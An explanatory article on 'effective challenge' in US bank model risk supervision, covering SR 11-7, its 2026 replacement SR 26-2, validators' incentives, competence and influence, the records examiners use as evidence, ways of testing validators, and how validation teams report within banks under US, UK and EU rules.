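# Effective challenge and the independence of model validators

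## What effective challenge means in bank supervision

Effective challenge is the principle in bank supervision that people who did not build a bank's models should examine them critically, and that the bank should change the models when those reviewers find something wrong. American supervisors set out this principle in April 2011 in Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7 (SR 11-7) and its attached guidance. In April 2026 they replaced that guidance with SR 26-2, which keeps the principle in different words.

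The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) wrote the 2011 guidance together. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), and all three agencies issued its successor. The Federal Reserve is the US central bank and supervises bank holding companies and some state banks. The OCC supervises national banks, and the FDIC insures deposits and supervises other state banks.

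### Models and the people around them

A bank model turns data into an estimate that the bank acts on. A simple credit model uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment record to estimate the probability of default, which helps the bank decide whether to lend and at what rate. Other models value securities, forecast losses in a recession or help determine how much capital the bank must hold. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), attached to SR 11-7, defines a model broadly as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. The input can be expert opinion, as long as the output is numerical.

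Model risk is the possible harm from errors in a model's data, mathematics or computer code, or from using a sound model for something it does not fit. For example, managers may apply a model fitted to salaried borrowers to the self-employed. Banks use models outside their intended purpose deliberately when they extend them to new products, and accidentally when markets or customers change and the models stay the same.

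Developers choose a model's data, method and assumptions. The model owner, usually in the business unit that relies on the model, is accountable for its use and performance and must make sure it is validated and approved. Users, such as loan officers and traders, work with the output. Validators check whether the model works as intended and where its limits lie. They review the reasoning and evidence behind the design, monitor whether the model still performs as conditions change, and compare its estimates with actual outcomes. They record each defect as a finding, normally with a severity rating and a deadline for repair.

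Banks commonly sort these people into three lines of defence. The first line is the business units that take the risk, including the model owners and often the developers. The second line is the risk function under the chief risk officer. It checks the first line independently and normally includes the validators. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two.

The phrase "three lines of defence" does not occur in the 2011 guidance (SR 11-7), although Osterrieder (2025) applies it to that framework in his course slides. The guidance divides roles slightly differently, into ownership, controls and compliance, and treats internal audit separately. Ownership corresponds to the first line and controls to the second. Compliance is a duty of both owners and control staff, so it has no line of its own. Auditors assess whether the validators are objective, competent and senior enough,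 and have the right incentives to find and report defects. They do not repeat the validators' work. An auditor who has done some of the validation should not then assess the whole framework.

The Federal Reserve and OCC thought that criticism from a model's developers and users could be healthy, since it makes developers justify their assumptions, but they did not think it was enough. Users tend to look at the parts of a model that affect their own measured performance or pay, and they are less likely to object to a result that favours them. If a trading desk's valuation model overstates what its positions are worth, for example, the desk's reported profit goes up, and the traders who work with the model every day have the least reason to complain. Good results can also mislead users into thinking that the model carries little risk. Developers know the model better than anyone, but a validator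 cannot treat their account of it as objective or rely on it alone.

### The 2011 definition and its three conditions

The Federal Reserve and OCC defined effective challenge as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and assumptions and "produce appropriate changes". Under this definition, even an excellent critique by a validator is not effective challenge if the bank files it away and changes nothing. The agencies said that effective challenge depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

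**Incentives** were meant to encourage validators to be candid. A validator who reports a serious flaw makes work for colleagues and may delay a product, so keeping quiet is often easier. The agencies thought the incentive to speak is stronger when challengers are further removed from model development and when pay and corporate culture support them. In general, validators should not be responsible for developing or using the model and should have no stake in whether it passes.

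The agencies treated this separation as a way to help align the validator's incentives with the purpose of validation. They wrote that independence "is not an end in itself" and should be judged by people's actions and the results. They therefore accepted that developers and users might do some of the validation, as long as an independent party reviewed that work critically and did further checks.

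**Competence** was meant to ensure that validators could find a model's flaws. They need the technical knowledge and modelling skill to analyse the model, and they need to know the business that uses it. A good statistician might confirm that a default model fits its historical data but miss that the bank has since loosened its lending standards, so that new borrowers no longer resemble the old ones.

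**Influence** was meant to ensure that the bank responded to validators' challenges. It comes from explicit authority, stature within the bank and the support of senior management. Validators should be able to challenge developers and users openly and take their findings to more senior people. Whoever they report to should have enough influence to get problems fixed in good time. Control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. If validation finds significant deficiencies, the bank should bar the model or allow its use only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies are fixed. If they are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model.

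### Why the conditions have to hold together

An invented example shows how the conditions interact. Suppose that validators notice a flaw in a model with probability 0.8, that they report a flaw they have noticed with probability 0.7, and that the bank acts on a reported flaw with probability 0.5. Noticing depends mainly on competence, reporting on incentives and action on influence. The share of flaws that the bank corrects is the product of the three:

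0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28

So the bank corrects 28 per cent of its flaws, although its validators notice 80 per cent of them. If it hires better modellers and detection becomes perfect, the share rises only to 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If it instead keeps detection at 80 per cent and acts on 90 per cent of what validators report, the share rises to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.50. Perfect detection and perfect reporting together would also give 0.50, because the bank would still act on only half of what validators reported.

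The corrected share cannot exceed the smallest of the three probabilities. Raising any one of them by a given proportion raises the share by the same proportion, but a probability of 0.8 can rise by at most a quarter, while one of 0.5 can double. A bank that wants to spend money on model risk should therefore find out where its findings get lost before it hires more quantitative staff.

The calculation changes one probability while holding the other two fixed, which is probably too simple. Validators have more reason to report a flaw if the bank acted on their earlier findings, and may stop reporting if it didn't. If so, raising the probability that the bank acts would do more good than the calculation suggests. The example also treats every flaw as equally serious and leaves out mistaken findings. A bank that acted on everything its validators reported would sometimes damage a sound model,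 so giving validators more influence is worthwhile only if they are competent.

### The 2026 wording

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026; SR 26-2 letter and attachment) gives a new two-sentence definition of effective challenge. The table compares its clauses with those of the 2011 definition.

| Element | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who challenges | "objective, informed parties" | "objective experts" |
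| What they look for | the model's limitations and assumptions | model risk |
| What follows | they "produce appropriate changes" | they "effect appropriate changes throughout the model lifecycle" |
| Knowledge | competence: technical knowledge and modelling skills | "appropriate expertise" for a critical and objective challenge |
| Reason to speak | incentives: separation from development, pay, corporate culture | "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
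| Power to change things | influence: explicit authority, stature, support from senior management | "organizational standing and influence to effect any change" |

Most of the definition's clauses changed very little. "Experts" is, if anything, stricter than the earlier "informed parties". The definition now mentions the lifecycle, from development to ongoing monitoring, which the 2011 guidance covered in its passages on continuing validation. The definition still includes influence, but the agencies no longer list its sources.

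The clause on incentives changed most. The 2011 wording treated independence as one way to give validators a reason to speak up, alongside pay and culture. The 2026 wording makes independence itself the condition, with objectivity as its purpose. But a validation team can be separate from the developers and still have a poor incentive to find fault, for example if it earns a bonus for every model it approves before a launch date. The 2011 wording covers this case directly because it names pay. Under the 2026 wording, a critic would first have to argue that the team's independence is not "sufficient".

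The 2026 guidance still mentions incentives in a later passage on roles and responsibilities, which gives misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as an example of a conflict of interest. The guidance does not mention pay or culture anywhere.

Lawyers and practitioners have read the change differently. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, describes the independence of validation as "de-emphasized". It cites the removal of detail about reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge, and a new remark that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure. Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* advises regional and community banks to expect continued scrutiny of whether their validation is sufficiently independent and technically capable.

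Both readings seem defensible. The remark about structure changes less than it appears to, since the agencies already wanted to judge independence by results in 2011. But the 2011 text also told banks how to produce independence, and most of that instruction is gone. Its removal matters mainly for banks that resist challenge, which now have less guidance to justify departing from.

### Scope and legal weight of SR 26-2

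The legal tone changed more than the definition. The 2011 guidance uses the word "should" on nearly every page, while the 2026 guidance uses it only in a footnote. The agencies now describe what "sound practice involves" or what banks "generally" do. They also state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism means formal complaints that examiners raise with a bank's management and that the bank must resolve, such as a "matter requiring attention".

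A footnote preserves some of the agencies' old power by letting them act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) similarly states that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. An examiner therefore cannot fault a bank simply because its validators lack standing. The examiner can act if weak validation has allowed an unsafe practice, although by then the harm may be close.

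The 2011 text was guidance too, but banks treated it almost as a rulebook. Orrick recounts that it drove heavy spending on validation cycles, documentation and organisational structure. Industry feedback suggested that examiners and banks applied it more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The OCC (2026) presented the rewrite as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden. The change probably weakened validators' position in disputes with business units. They could once point to a text that everyone expected examiners to enforce, and SR 26-2 gives them much less support of that kind.

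The 2026 guidance is also narrower in scope. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the original SR 11-7 letter, addressed all the banking organisations that the Federal Reserve supervises, with allowance for their size and complexity. The agencies expect the 2026 guidance to be most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. Orrick gives the earlier threshold as $1 billion. Smaller banks can still come within the 2026 guidance if their models are numerous and complex, or if they do business outside traditional community banking.

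Even at large banks, fewer calculations now count as models. The definition requires a "complex" method, drops mathematical theory from the list of qualifying theories, and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A bank may also classify a model as immaterial after considering its purpose and how much depends on it. The bank then needs only to identify the model and monitor its performance and the conditions that could make it material. A model wrongly classified as immaterial may therefore never undergo critical review. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the 2026 guidance sets no interval and accepts that banks may use a model before validating it when the business need is urgent.

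SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or agentic AI, which takes actions with limited human direction. The agencies called them "novel and rapidly evolving" and left each bank to choose controls through its own risk management. Other machine learning models remain within scope. In an April 2026 bulletin, the OCC said the agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners had usable tools without new rules.

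In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for artificial intelligence systems, which it calls by the administration's new term, "super intelligence". Controls may become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, and more consequential uses may warrant "more independent validation". The framework ranks risk by what a system can do, so a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may need closer control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

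People who approve an AI system's actions need expertise, information, authority and the capacity to reject or stop them, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. This list covers competence and influence fairly well but leaves out incentives, although a reviewer who has to clear hundreds of outputs a day has an obvious incentive to approve them. The framework is also optional for banks. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that departing from it is not in itself grounds for a matter requiring attention. Banks may also adapt independence, among other features, to the particular use, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

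All of these texts apply only to banks under US supervision. The United Kingdom has its own supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23. According to Moody's *One inventory, one lifecycle*, it extends model risk management to a wider set of decision-support tools and to AI components inside workflows. That describes which tools a bank has to govern, but does not show that British supervisors set the same three conditions for the people who challenge those tools.

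## How banks and supervisors show that challenge is real

Bank examiners usually arrive after the argument over a model has ended and have to judge it from the files. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested looking at how full and clear the documentation is, what problems objective reviewers identified, and what managers did about them. These files are good evidence of a validator's influence and partial evidence of competence, but they show very little about incentives because there is usually no record when a validator decides to keep quiet.

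### The records that a challenge leaves

Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate how likely small businesses are to default on their loans. The developers left out every loan that a customer refinanced within a year, because those loans had short repayment histories. Many of these customers refinanced because they were struggling, so the model makes small-business lending look safer than it is.

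The validator begins with a plan, which the OCC, in the model risk booklet of its handbook for examiners, expected to cover the scope, approach, schedule, resources and specific tasks. If the validator wrote the plan before testing began, an examiner can compare it with the final report and ask why any test was dropped. The plan is also modest evidence of competence, since a task such as "check which loans the developers excluded" suggests that the validator knows where models of this kind tend to go wrong. It can't show that the validator has influence, because nobody has yet had to act on it.

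Most of the evidence of a validator's competence is in the validation report, in the work that the developers had not already done. The 2011 guidance called for validators to do extra analysis where necessary and to compare the model with alternatives. A validator who puts the refinanced loans back into the data, refits the model and finds that the estimated default rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent has demonstrated skill. If the report merely repeats the developers' view that their data are suitable, it shows only that someone read their document. But a section that reports no problems with the data looks the same whether the data were sound, the validator missed a problem, or the validator found one and left it out.

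The findings log records each defect with its severity, the date the validator raised it, the deadline and the date of closure. An examiner can use it to see whether the bank repaired serious defects on time, which is evidence of the validator's influence. The closure date alone is weak evidence, because a bank can close a finding without repairing the model. In this example, the bank might add half a percentage point to every estimate and close the finding while the refinanced customers are still missing from the data. The OCC warned that such adjustments should not discourage a bank from improving the model.

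If the bank keeps old versions of the log, an examiner may also find hints about incentives there. The examiner has reason to ask why a finding fell from high to low severity in the week before launch with no new evidence. If each edit overwrites the last one, the log won't show that the rating changed.

The developer's written reply helps to show whether the validator was right. If the developer answers that the bank excluded only 40 of 9,000 loans and that restoring them barely changes the estimate, the validator should lower the severity of the finding or withdraw it. A few withdrawals with good reasons are a good sign. A reply in which the developer accepts every point and promises repairs at some later redevelopment is harder to interpret. The developer may agree, or may have learned that agreeing has no consequences.

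Committee minutes can be especially strong evidence of a validator's influence when they show that the validator and the model owner disagreed in front of the committee, and that the committee sided with the validator even though this delayed a launch or reduced a profit. Unanimous approvals are much weaker evidence. The OCC told examiners to look in the minutes for signs that directors had the relevant facts, understood the risks, deliberated over significant issues and acted independently. It also expected the risk function to tell senior management and the board where its opinion of a risk differed from the business unit's. If several years of board papers contain no such difference, disagreements are probably not reaching the board. Minutes provide almost no evidence of the validator's competence, since most committee members see only a summary of the technical work.

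Changes to models are the best evidence of influence. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that influence may be demonstrated by "a pattern of actual instances" in which validation led to appropriate changes in models or their use. To establish such a pattern, an examiner has to connect each change to a finding, because the developer may have planned the change anyway. The OCC's examiners therefore checked for a change history that recorded the version, the reasons, the tests and the approvals. Changes that disrupt a bank's plans are stronger evidence than minor ones, so a three-month launch delay caused by a validator counts for more than many small corrections to documentation.

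The change also has to improve the model. The 2011 guidance recommended running the original and adjusted models in parallel and comparing both with actual outcomes. If the version with the refinanced loans predicts next year's defaults better, the validator was right, and the bank has evidence that the validator is competent as well as influential. If it does no better, the developers probably have more work to do.

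To assess incentives, examiners have to look at the terms of validators' jobs as well as their work. The OCC told examiners to consider whether pay and appraisals depended on the quality of validations and the degree of critical, unbiased review. They could also read internal audit's assessment of the validators. This evidence shows what the bank officially rewards, but not what a validator expects to happen after blocking a senior trader's model.

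### What supervisors ask for

Under the OCC's booklet, examiners sampled validation reports and model documentation. They checked the model inventory, the bank's central list of its models, for validation dates, open issues, restrictions and exceptions. They also looked at what the board received, which might include counts of high-risk models, provisional approvals, overdue validations and models in use without validation. They then checked how management had responded to findings and whether senior management and the board had reviewed the results. Finally, they rated the quality of model risk management as strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak.

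The booklet also contained an optional questionnaire on which examiners marked yes or no to whether control staff were "providing credible effective challenge" to business units. The answer meant very little without the documents and comments that the examiner entered beside it. The procedures for tracing findings were a better test because examiners who followed them had to look at particular cases.

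The OCC rescinded the booklet on 17 April 2026 in the bulletin that announced the new interagency guidance, SR 26-2. The frequency and scope of validation had already become somewhat weaker evidence of challenge, because the OCC (2025) had told community banks that it would not criticise a bank solely for the frequency or scope it had reasonably chosen. SR 26-2 contains no equivalent of the old examination steps. The Federal Reserve and OCC now say only that good documentation can help a bank to track recommendations, responses and exceptions, and to manage repairs. Examiners can presumably still ask for the same files, but a bank with thin files has less reason to worry.

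British supervisors still include all three conditions for effective challenge. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set them out in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement covers UK banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Under it, validators need technical expertise and familiarity with the business, as well as the organisational standing and incentives to report limitations promptly. The American definition of 2026 no longer names incentives as a condition for validators.

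Each bank must assess itself against the principles at least once a year, write a plan to fix any shortcomings, and give the assessment and the plan to its board. The authority does not routinely collect these documents, but the bank should be able to produce them on request. The inventory should record validators' findings, any fixes still outstanding, the names of the people responsible for validation and the date of the last validation. The person or body that approves a model should ensure that the bank acts on validators' recommendations, so that a supervisor knows whom to ask if the bank has not done so.

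The weakness of this arrangement is that a bank assesses itself, and the people who write the assessment may have designed the process they are judging. As one safeguard, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects internal audit to verify independently that validators have enough experience, expertise, standing and incentives. This works only if the auditors know enough about models to recognise a poor validation. The authority also expects bank policies to include a way of monitoring whether validation is effective, but leaves the method to the bank.

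*Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), a study of 44 banks by the trade publication Risk.net, reports strong validation before models go into use but ad hoc escalation when models breach their limits, even at some large lenders. Many of the banks have no documented plans for the failure of their top-tier models. Banks also complained that low-risk models get too much review while the workload stretches validation teams. On this evidence, an examiner might learn more from what happened after a model was approved than from another approval file. However, the study covers only what banks do and document, and a documented validation can still miss serious flaws.

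### Why simple counts mislead

Boards and examiners like counts because they can compare them from year to year, but most of the obvious counts can be explained in at least two ways.

| What the bank counts | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many findings per model | Validators look hard | Validators fill the log with minor points about documentation |
| Findings closed quickly | Managers repair defects | Validators accept adjustments in place of repairs |
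| No overdue validations | The bank employs enough validators | Validators shorten reviews to meet their dates |
| Few disputes at the risk committee | Validators and developers settle them on the evidence | Validators give way before the committee meets |

The rejection rate alone does not show how vigilant validators are, because it also depends on the quality of the developers. Suppose two banks each validate 100 models and reject 3, all of them seriously flawed. If the first bank had 4 seriously flawed models and the second had 30, the first bank's validators missed one and the second's missed 27.

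Withdrawn models can make a bank's rejection rate understate the effect of challenge. Suppose developers proposed 120 models and dropped 20 after validators' early comments, and validators then rejected 3 of the remaining 100. Challenge stopped 23 of the 120 proposals, or 19 per cent, but the bank reports a rejection rate of 3 per cent. A bank can find these cases if its inventory includes models under development and retired models, as both the OCC and the Prudential Regulation Authority expected, and if it records why each model was withdrawn. Some developers withdraw models for commercial reasons, so the bank has to read the explanations before it credits the validators.

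A count of rejected models is even less useful when the bank sets a target for it. Validators told to reject 10 per cent of models could comply by rejecting unimportant ones.

How models perform after approval is a fairer test of their validators. A bank can compare forecasts from models its validators approved three years ago with actual outcomes, and check whether the validators had warned about the ones that failed. It can also look at how often users correct a model's output by hand. If those corrections consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision, according to the 2011 guidance, and the bank can check whether its validators had noticed. These checks can be slow to reveal validators' mistakes, because a model of loan losses may look excellent throughout an economic expansion, when few borrowers default, and fail only in the recession.

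### Planting known errors

A bank can test its validators without waiting for a recession by giving them a model with deliberate errors. Software engineers call a similar method error seeding. Someone outside the validation team, perhaps in internal audit, takes a copy of a model and its documentation and inserts a known set of defects, such as a data step that silently deletes early defaults, a coefficient with the wrong sign, or a test that uses the same data as the original fit. The validators review the model as usual, without knowing which errors are deliberate. The organiser then counts how many of the inserted defects appear in their report.

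If the validators find 7 of 10 planted errors, their detection rate is about 70 per cent. If they also find 14 genuine flaws, and genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the model has about 20 genuine flaws (14 / 0.7), of which about 6 remain undiscovered.

Ten hidden errors are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. If validators find 7 of 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. If they find 70 of 100, it narrows to between 60 and 79 per cent. Hiding a hundred errors in one model would make it absurd, so a bank would have to spread them over many reviews, and the result would describe the team as a whole.

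Planted errors are also probably easier to find than real ones. The organiser can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and validators have probably thought of many of the same kinds. The most dangerous real flaws tend to be assumptions that everybody in the bank shares, which nobody will plant. The detection rate for planted errors is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the rate for real ones.

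The test can measure more than competence if the organiser uses a real model with a real launch date. The validators' working notes show which errors they noticed, and the final report shows which of those they reported. If an error is in the notes but not in the report, the validators had the skill to find it, so the likely cause is pressure or poor judgement about severity. This version is riskier. The organiser must keep a complete list of the planted errors and remove every one before the bank uses the model. It may also damage trust if validators feel the bank has set them a trap, so it seems wise to tell them in advance that such tests happen from time to time.

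### Comparing two independent reviews

A bank can also estimate how much its validators miss by having a second reviewer examine the same model from the beginning, without seeing the validator's report, and then comparing the two sets of findings. This method doesn't require planting errors. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release some fish, then see what share of a later catch is marked.

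Suppose the validator finds 20 flaws, the second reviewer finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the validator's 20, which is half. If the second reviewer finds half of all the flaws in the model, then 15 is half of the total, and the total is 30. In general:

estimated total = (validator's flaws × second reviewer's flaws) / shared flaws = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The validator therefore found about two thirds of the flaws, 20 out of about 30. Together the two found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, which leaves about 5 that neither has seen. These figures are approximate. If the two had shared 8 flaws instead of 10, the estimated total would be 37.5, and if they had shared 12, it would be 25.

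The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find a flaw the validator found than one the validator missed. Reviewers with the same training violate this assumption because they have read the same textbooks and run the same standard tests, so they tend to find and overlook the same flaws. This increases the overlap between their lists, which lowers the estimated total because the formula divides by the overlap.

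Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model has 60 flaws. Thirty are statistical flaws that both reviewers know how to look for, and the other 30 come from a change in how the bank's sales staff choose customers, which neither reviewer knows about. Among the statistical flaws, the validator finds 20, the second reviewer finds 15 and they share 10. The lists are the same as in the first calculation, so the estimate is again 30, but the validator has now found only one third of the flaws. The bank could not tell from the lists which case it was in.

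Milder differences in difficulty have a similar effect, even when the reviewers work separately. Suppose a model has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones. The validator finds 90 per cent of the easy flaws and 30 per cent of the hard ones, while the second reviewer finds 80 and 20 per cent. On average, the validator finds 60 flaws and the second reviewer finds 50, with 39 found by both. The formula then gives about 77 flaws, although the model has 100. For reviewers with similar backgrounds, the estimate is a lower bound on the number of flaws, and the validator's apparent success rate is an upper bound on the true rate.

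The obvious remedy is to choose a second reviewer with a different background, such as someone from lending operations or a modeller from another industry. The bank must still have both people review the whole model. If the validator concentrates on the data and the second reviewer on the computer code, they may share only 4 flaws, and the formula gives 20 × 15 / 4 = 75, which is probably far too many. Mistaken findings also raise the estimate. If 3 of the second reviewer's 15 findings are mistaken and none of those 3 is on the validator's list, removing them lowers the estimate from 30 to 24. Someone therefore has to check both lists for mistakes and decide when two differently worded findings describe the same flaw.

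An ordinary periodic review can't replace a fresh review by a second person. The Federal Reserve and OCC accepted in 2011 that a periodic review might simply affirm earlier validation work, and a reviewer who starts from the earlier report will tend to repeat its findings. A fresh review requires good documentation, and the Prudential Regulation Authority expects a model's documentation to let an independent expert understand the model and replicate its results.

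Cost limits how often a bank can validate a model a second time. One large US bank in the Risk.net study has between 2,500 and 4,999 models, too many to validate twice. A bank could instead revalidate a small sample of its most important models each year. The sample should be random, because a validation team that chooses the models itself has an incentive to pick the ones it reviewed best.

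## Where validators sit in the organisation and whom they report to

A validator's reporting line is the chain of managers who assign and appraise the validator's work and can move the validator to another job. Banks usually put validators inside the team that builds the models, in a separate team under the same executive, in a unit of the risk function under the chief risk officer (CRO), or in some mixture of these. The choice affects who can reassign or overrule a validator, and how much the validator learns about how the developers built a model.

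The small-business lending model from the previous section shows the differences. Its developers left out every loan that a customer refinanced within a year, which made the lending look safer than it was. Suppose a validator is reviewing this model shortly before the head of small-business lending wants to start using it.

### The four arrangements

At a small bank, the validator may be a member of the modelling team. The validator then probably heard the developers discuss how to treat refinanced loans, and can open the code, the raw data and abandoned versions of the model. But the head of modelling has to deliver the model and also decides what the validator works on next. If the validator objects, the head can overrule the objection, lower its severity or give the review to someone else, and people outside the team may never hear about it. In some teams, colleagues validate each other's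 models, which gives each a further reason to be lenient.

A bank can instead give validation its own team but keep it under the same executive as modelling, such as a head of analytics. The head of modelling can then no longer reassign the validator. If the two team heads disagree, they have to go to the executive, who hears both sides but has probably promised the business a working model. The validators may still have access to the developers' systems, but they miss the developers' daily conversations. They might discover the missing loans only by comparing the raw data with the data the developers used. This arrangement depends heavily on the executive, who may want strong validators if they have to answer for the model's failures as well as its launch date.

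If the validators work under the CRO and the developers work for the business, the head of small-business lending has no authority over the validators and has to persuade the CRO or appeal to the chief executive. The CRO can still reassign or overrule a validator, but usually has less to gain from the launch, depending partly on the CRO's own pay and rank. The bank also has to keep the CRO post filled, and Silicon Valley Bank had no CRO for much of 2022, the year before it failed. The validators still mostly see what the developers hand over, which may be only the final code and data and a document describing them. If the document doesn't mention the refinanced loans, the validators have to think to ask about them.

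Reporting to the CRO does not always separate validators from developers, because some banks also build models in the risk function, and the CRO may then manage both teams. For counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other side of a trade defaults, EU law requires the risk control unit to design the system for managing it.

In a mixed arrangement, some validators work in the business lines and others in a central unit. The business-line validators might test the model in detail, while the central unit reviews their work and decides whether to approve it. The head of small-business lending can reassign the validators in that business but not those in the central unit. The arrangement can combine close knowledge with authority, but the central unit learns about the model largely from people who work for the business. If a business-line validator knows about the missing loans but does not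 report them, the central reviewers will probably miss them.

### What EU rules allow

EU rules are more specific about these arrangements than the American guidance. They cover internal models, which banks use with a supervisor's permission to calculate how much capital they need. The ECB (2026), the European Central Bank, supervises the largest banks in the euro area and explains in a guide how it applies these rules. It accepts three ways of separating validators from developers:

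- two units that report to different members of senior management
- two units that report to the same member of senior management
- separate staff within one unit

A bank's choice of arrangement should reflect its size and the complexity of its risks. The ECB expects large and complex banks to choose the most robust option, which is presumably two units under different senior managers. Senior management means roughly the level just below the executive members of the board.

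If the validation and modelling units share a senior manager, both must report to that person directly and work separately at every level below. The head of validation therefore cannot report to the head of modelling. A bank with this structure must also meet extra conditions in the European Commission's (2022) regulation on how supervisors assess banks' credit risk models, and internal audit should check regularly that it does.

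The ECB thinks that having separate developers and validators within one unit could suit small legal entities that supervisors have not classed as systemically important, that is, as entities whose failure could threaten the wider financial system. These entities must also meet extra conditions, and their developers and validators must form different sub-teams with different tasks, so colleagues could not simply take turns building and validating models. The ECB counts design, implementation and monitoring as parts of development, so someone who monitors a model's performance for the developers shouldn't validate it either.

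The ECB's list does not include a mixed arrangement, so a bank with validators in its business lines would presumably have to show that it had separated each of them from the developers in one of the three accepted ways.

The European Commission's regulation also requires supervisors to verify that a model's documentation lets third parties understand the reasoning behind it, including its assumptions and any human judgements, and replicate its development. This helps validators who work far from the developers. To replicate the small-business model, for example, they would have to learn that its developers had excluded the refinanced loans, though they would still need to recognise that the exclusion matters.

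The ECB describes its guide as an explanation of existing law and says it will consider each bank's circumstances. Banks still have a strong reason to follow it, since they need the ECB's permission to use these models. The rules on separation apply only to models that determine capital, so they don't restrict where a bank places the validators of a model used only to decide which customers receive a marketing letter.

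### How common the arrangements are

Three industry surveys give a rough picture of what banks do. The Risk Management Association (RMA, 2024), a trade body, surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at banks based in North America. Between July and September 2025, Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* (2025) covered 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, split roughly evenly between small, medium and large. ProSight (2026), a financial trade association, runs an annual survey that appears to continue RMA's. It collected its answers before American supervisors replaced their guidance in April 2026, and its article on the results does not give the number of respondents.

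| | RMA 2024 | Deloitte 2025 | ProSight 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an independent control group | 85% (64% in 2022) | no figure | 89% |
| Both in the business and in its own function | 3% (21% in 2022) | no figure | no figure |
| Whom the function or its head reports to | 88% to the CRO, the head of enterprise risk or the head of operational risk | 44% to the CRO, 40% to someone one level below | 54% to the CRO or deputy (61% in 2025), 31% to the head of enterprise risk (27%), 9% to the head of operational risk (5%) |

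An independent control group is a department, such as risk management, that does not take the risks it checks. In RMA's figures, most of the movement into these groups appears to have come from banks that gave up mixed arrangements. The share of banks with a mixed arrangement fell by 18 percentage points while the share with a control group rose by 21. If the categories don't overlap, the share with any other arrangement fell only from 15 to 12 per cent. RMA also found that 74 per cent of model developers worked in business lines, so putting validators in a control group usually separated them from developers.

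ProSight described reporting lines gradually shifting from the CRO and deputy to less senior risk managers. The evidence for this is weak. If a different 100 banks had answered each year, a fall from 61 to 54 per cent could easily be chance. About 380 banks would have had to answer each year for the fall to be statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level, or fewer if many of the same banks answered both times.

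The surveys measure reporting lines differently, so Deloitte's 44 per cent and ProSight's 54 per cent do not show that American validators are closer to the CRO. ProSight counted deputies together with the CRO, while many of the managers Deloitte placed one level below the CRO may be deputies. Deloitte asked about the head of model risk management, who is not always the head of validation. In 65 per cent of the large banks it surveyed, a stand-alone team handled model risk management, which includes writing policies and keeping the inventory. Deloitte considered it ideal to separate these tasks from validation. The validators at such a bank may therefore report to someone else, and those who write the findings may be several levels below the CRO.

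Deloitte found that 93 per cent of small banks, those with less than €30 billion in assets, had no more than about ten full-time validation staff. At 76 per cent of them, development also had ten or fewer. A bank with two developers and one validator would find it hard to put them under different senior managers, which may be why the ECB allows some small entities to keep them in one unit.

### Reporting lines in the financial crisis

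There is little direct evidence on whether reporting lines change results. The closest study is about CROs, not validators. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined 372 US banks. They recorded how each bank was organised in 2006, mostly from company filings, and then measured its share return from July 2007 to December 2008 and its return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital). Their regressions allowed for differences in size, capital, funding, lending, earlier returns and other characteristics.

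Information on the chief risk officer's (CRO's) reporting line was available for only 85 of the banks, mostly larger ones. The CRO reported directly to the board of directors at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. Banks whose CRO reported to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity in the crisis, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than the others. Having a CRO on the executive board had no significant effect on share returns, so the CRO's reporting line may matter more than a seat on that board.

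Aebi and colleagues attributed the result to a conflict of interest. A chief executive may want growth in sales, assets and profit, while the CRO's job is to limit the risks taken to achieve it. A CRO who reports to the chief executive is in a weak position to object, much like a validator who reports to the head of modelling.

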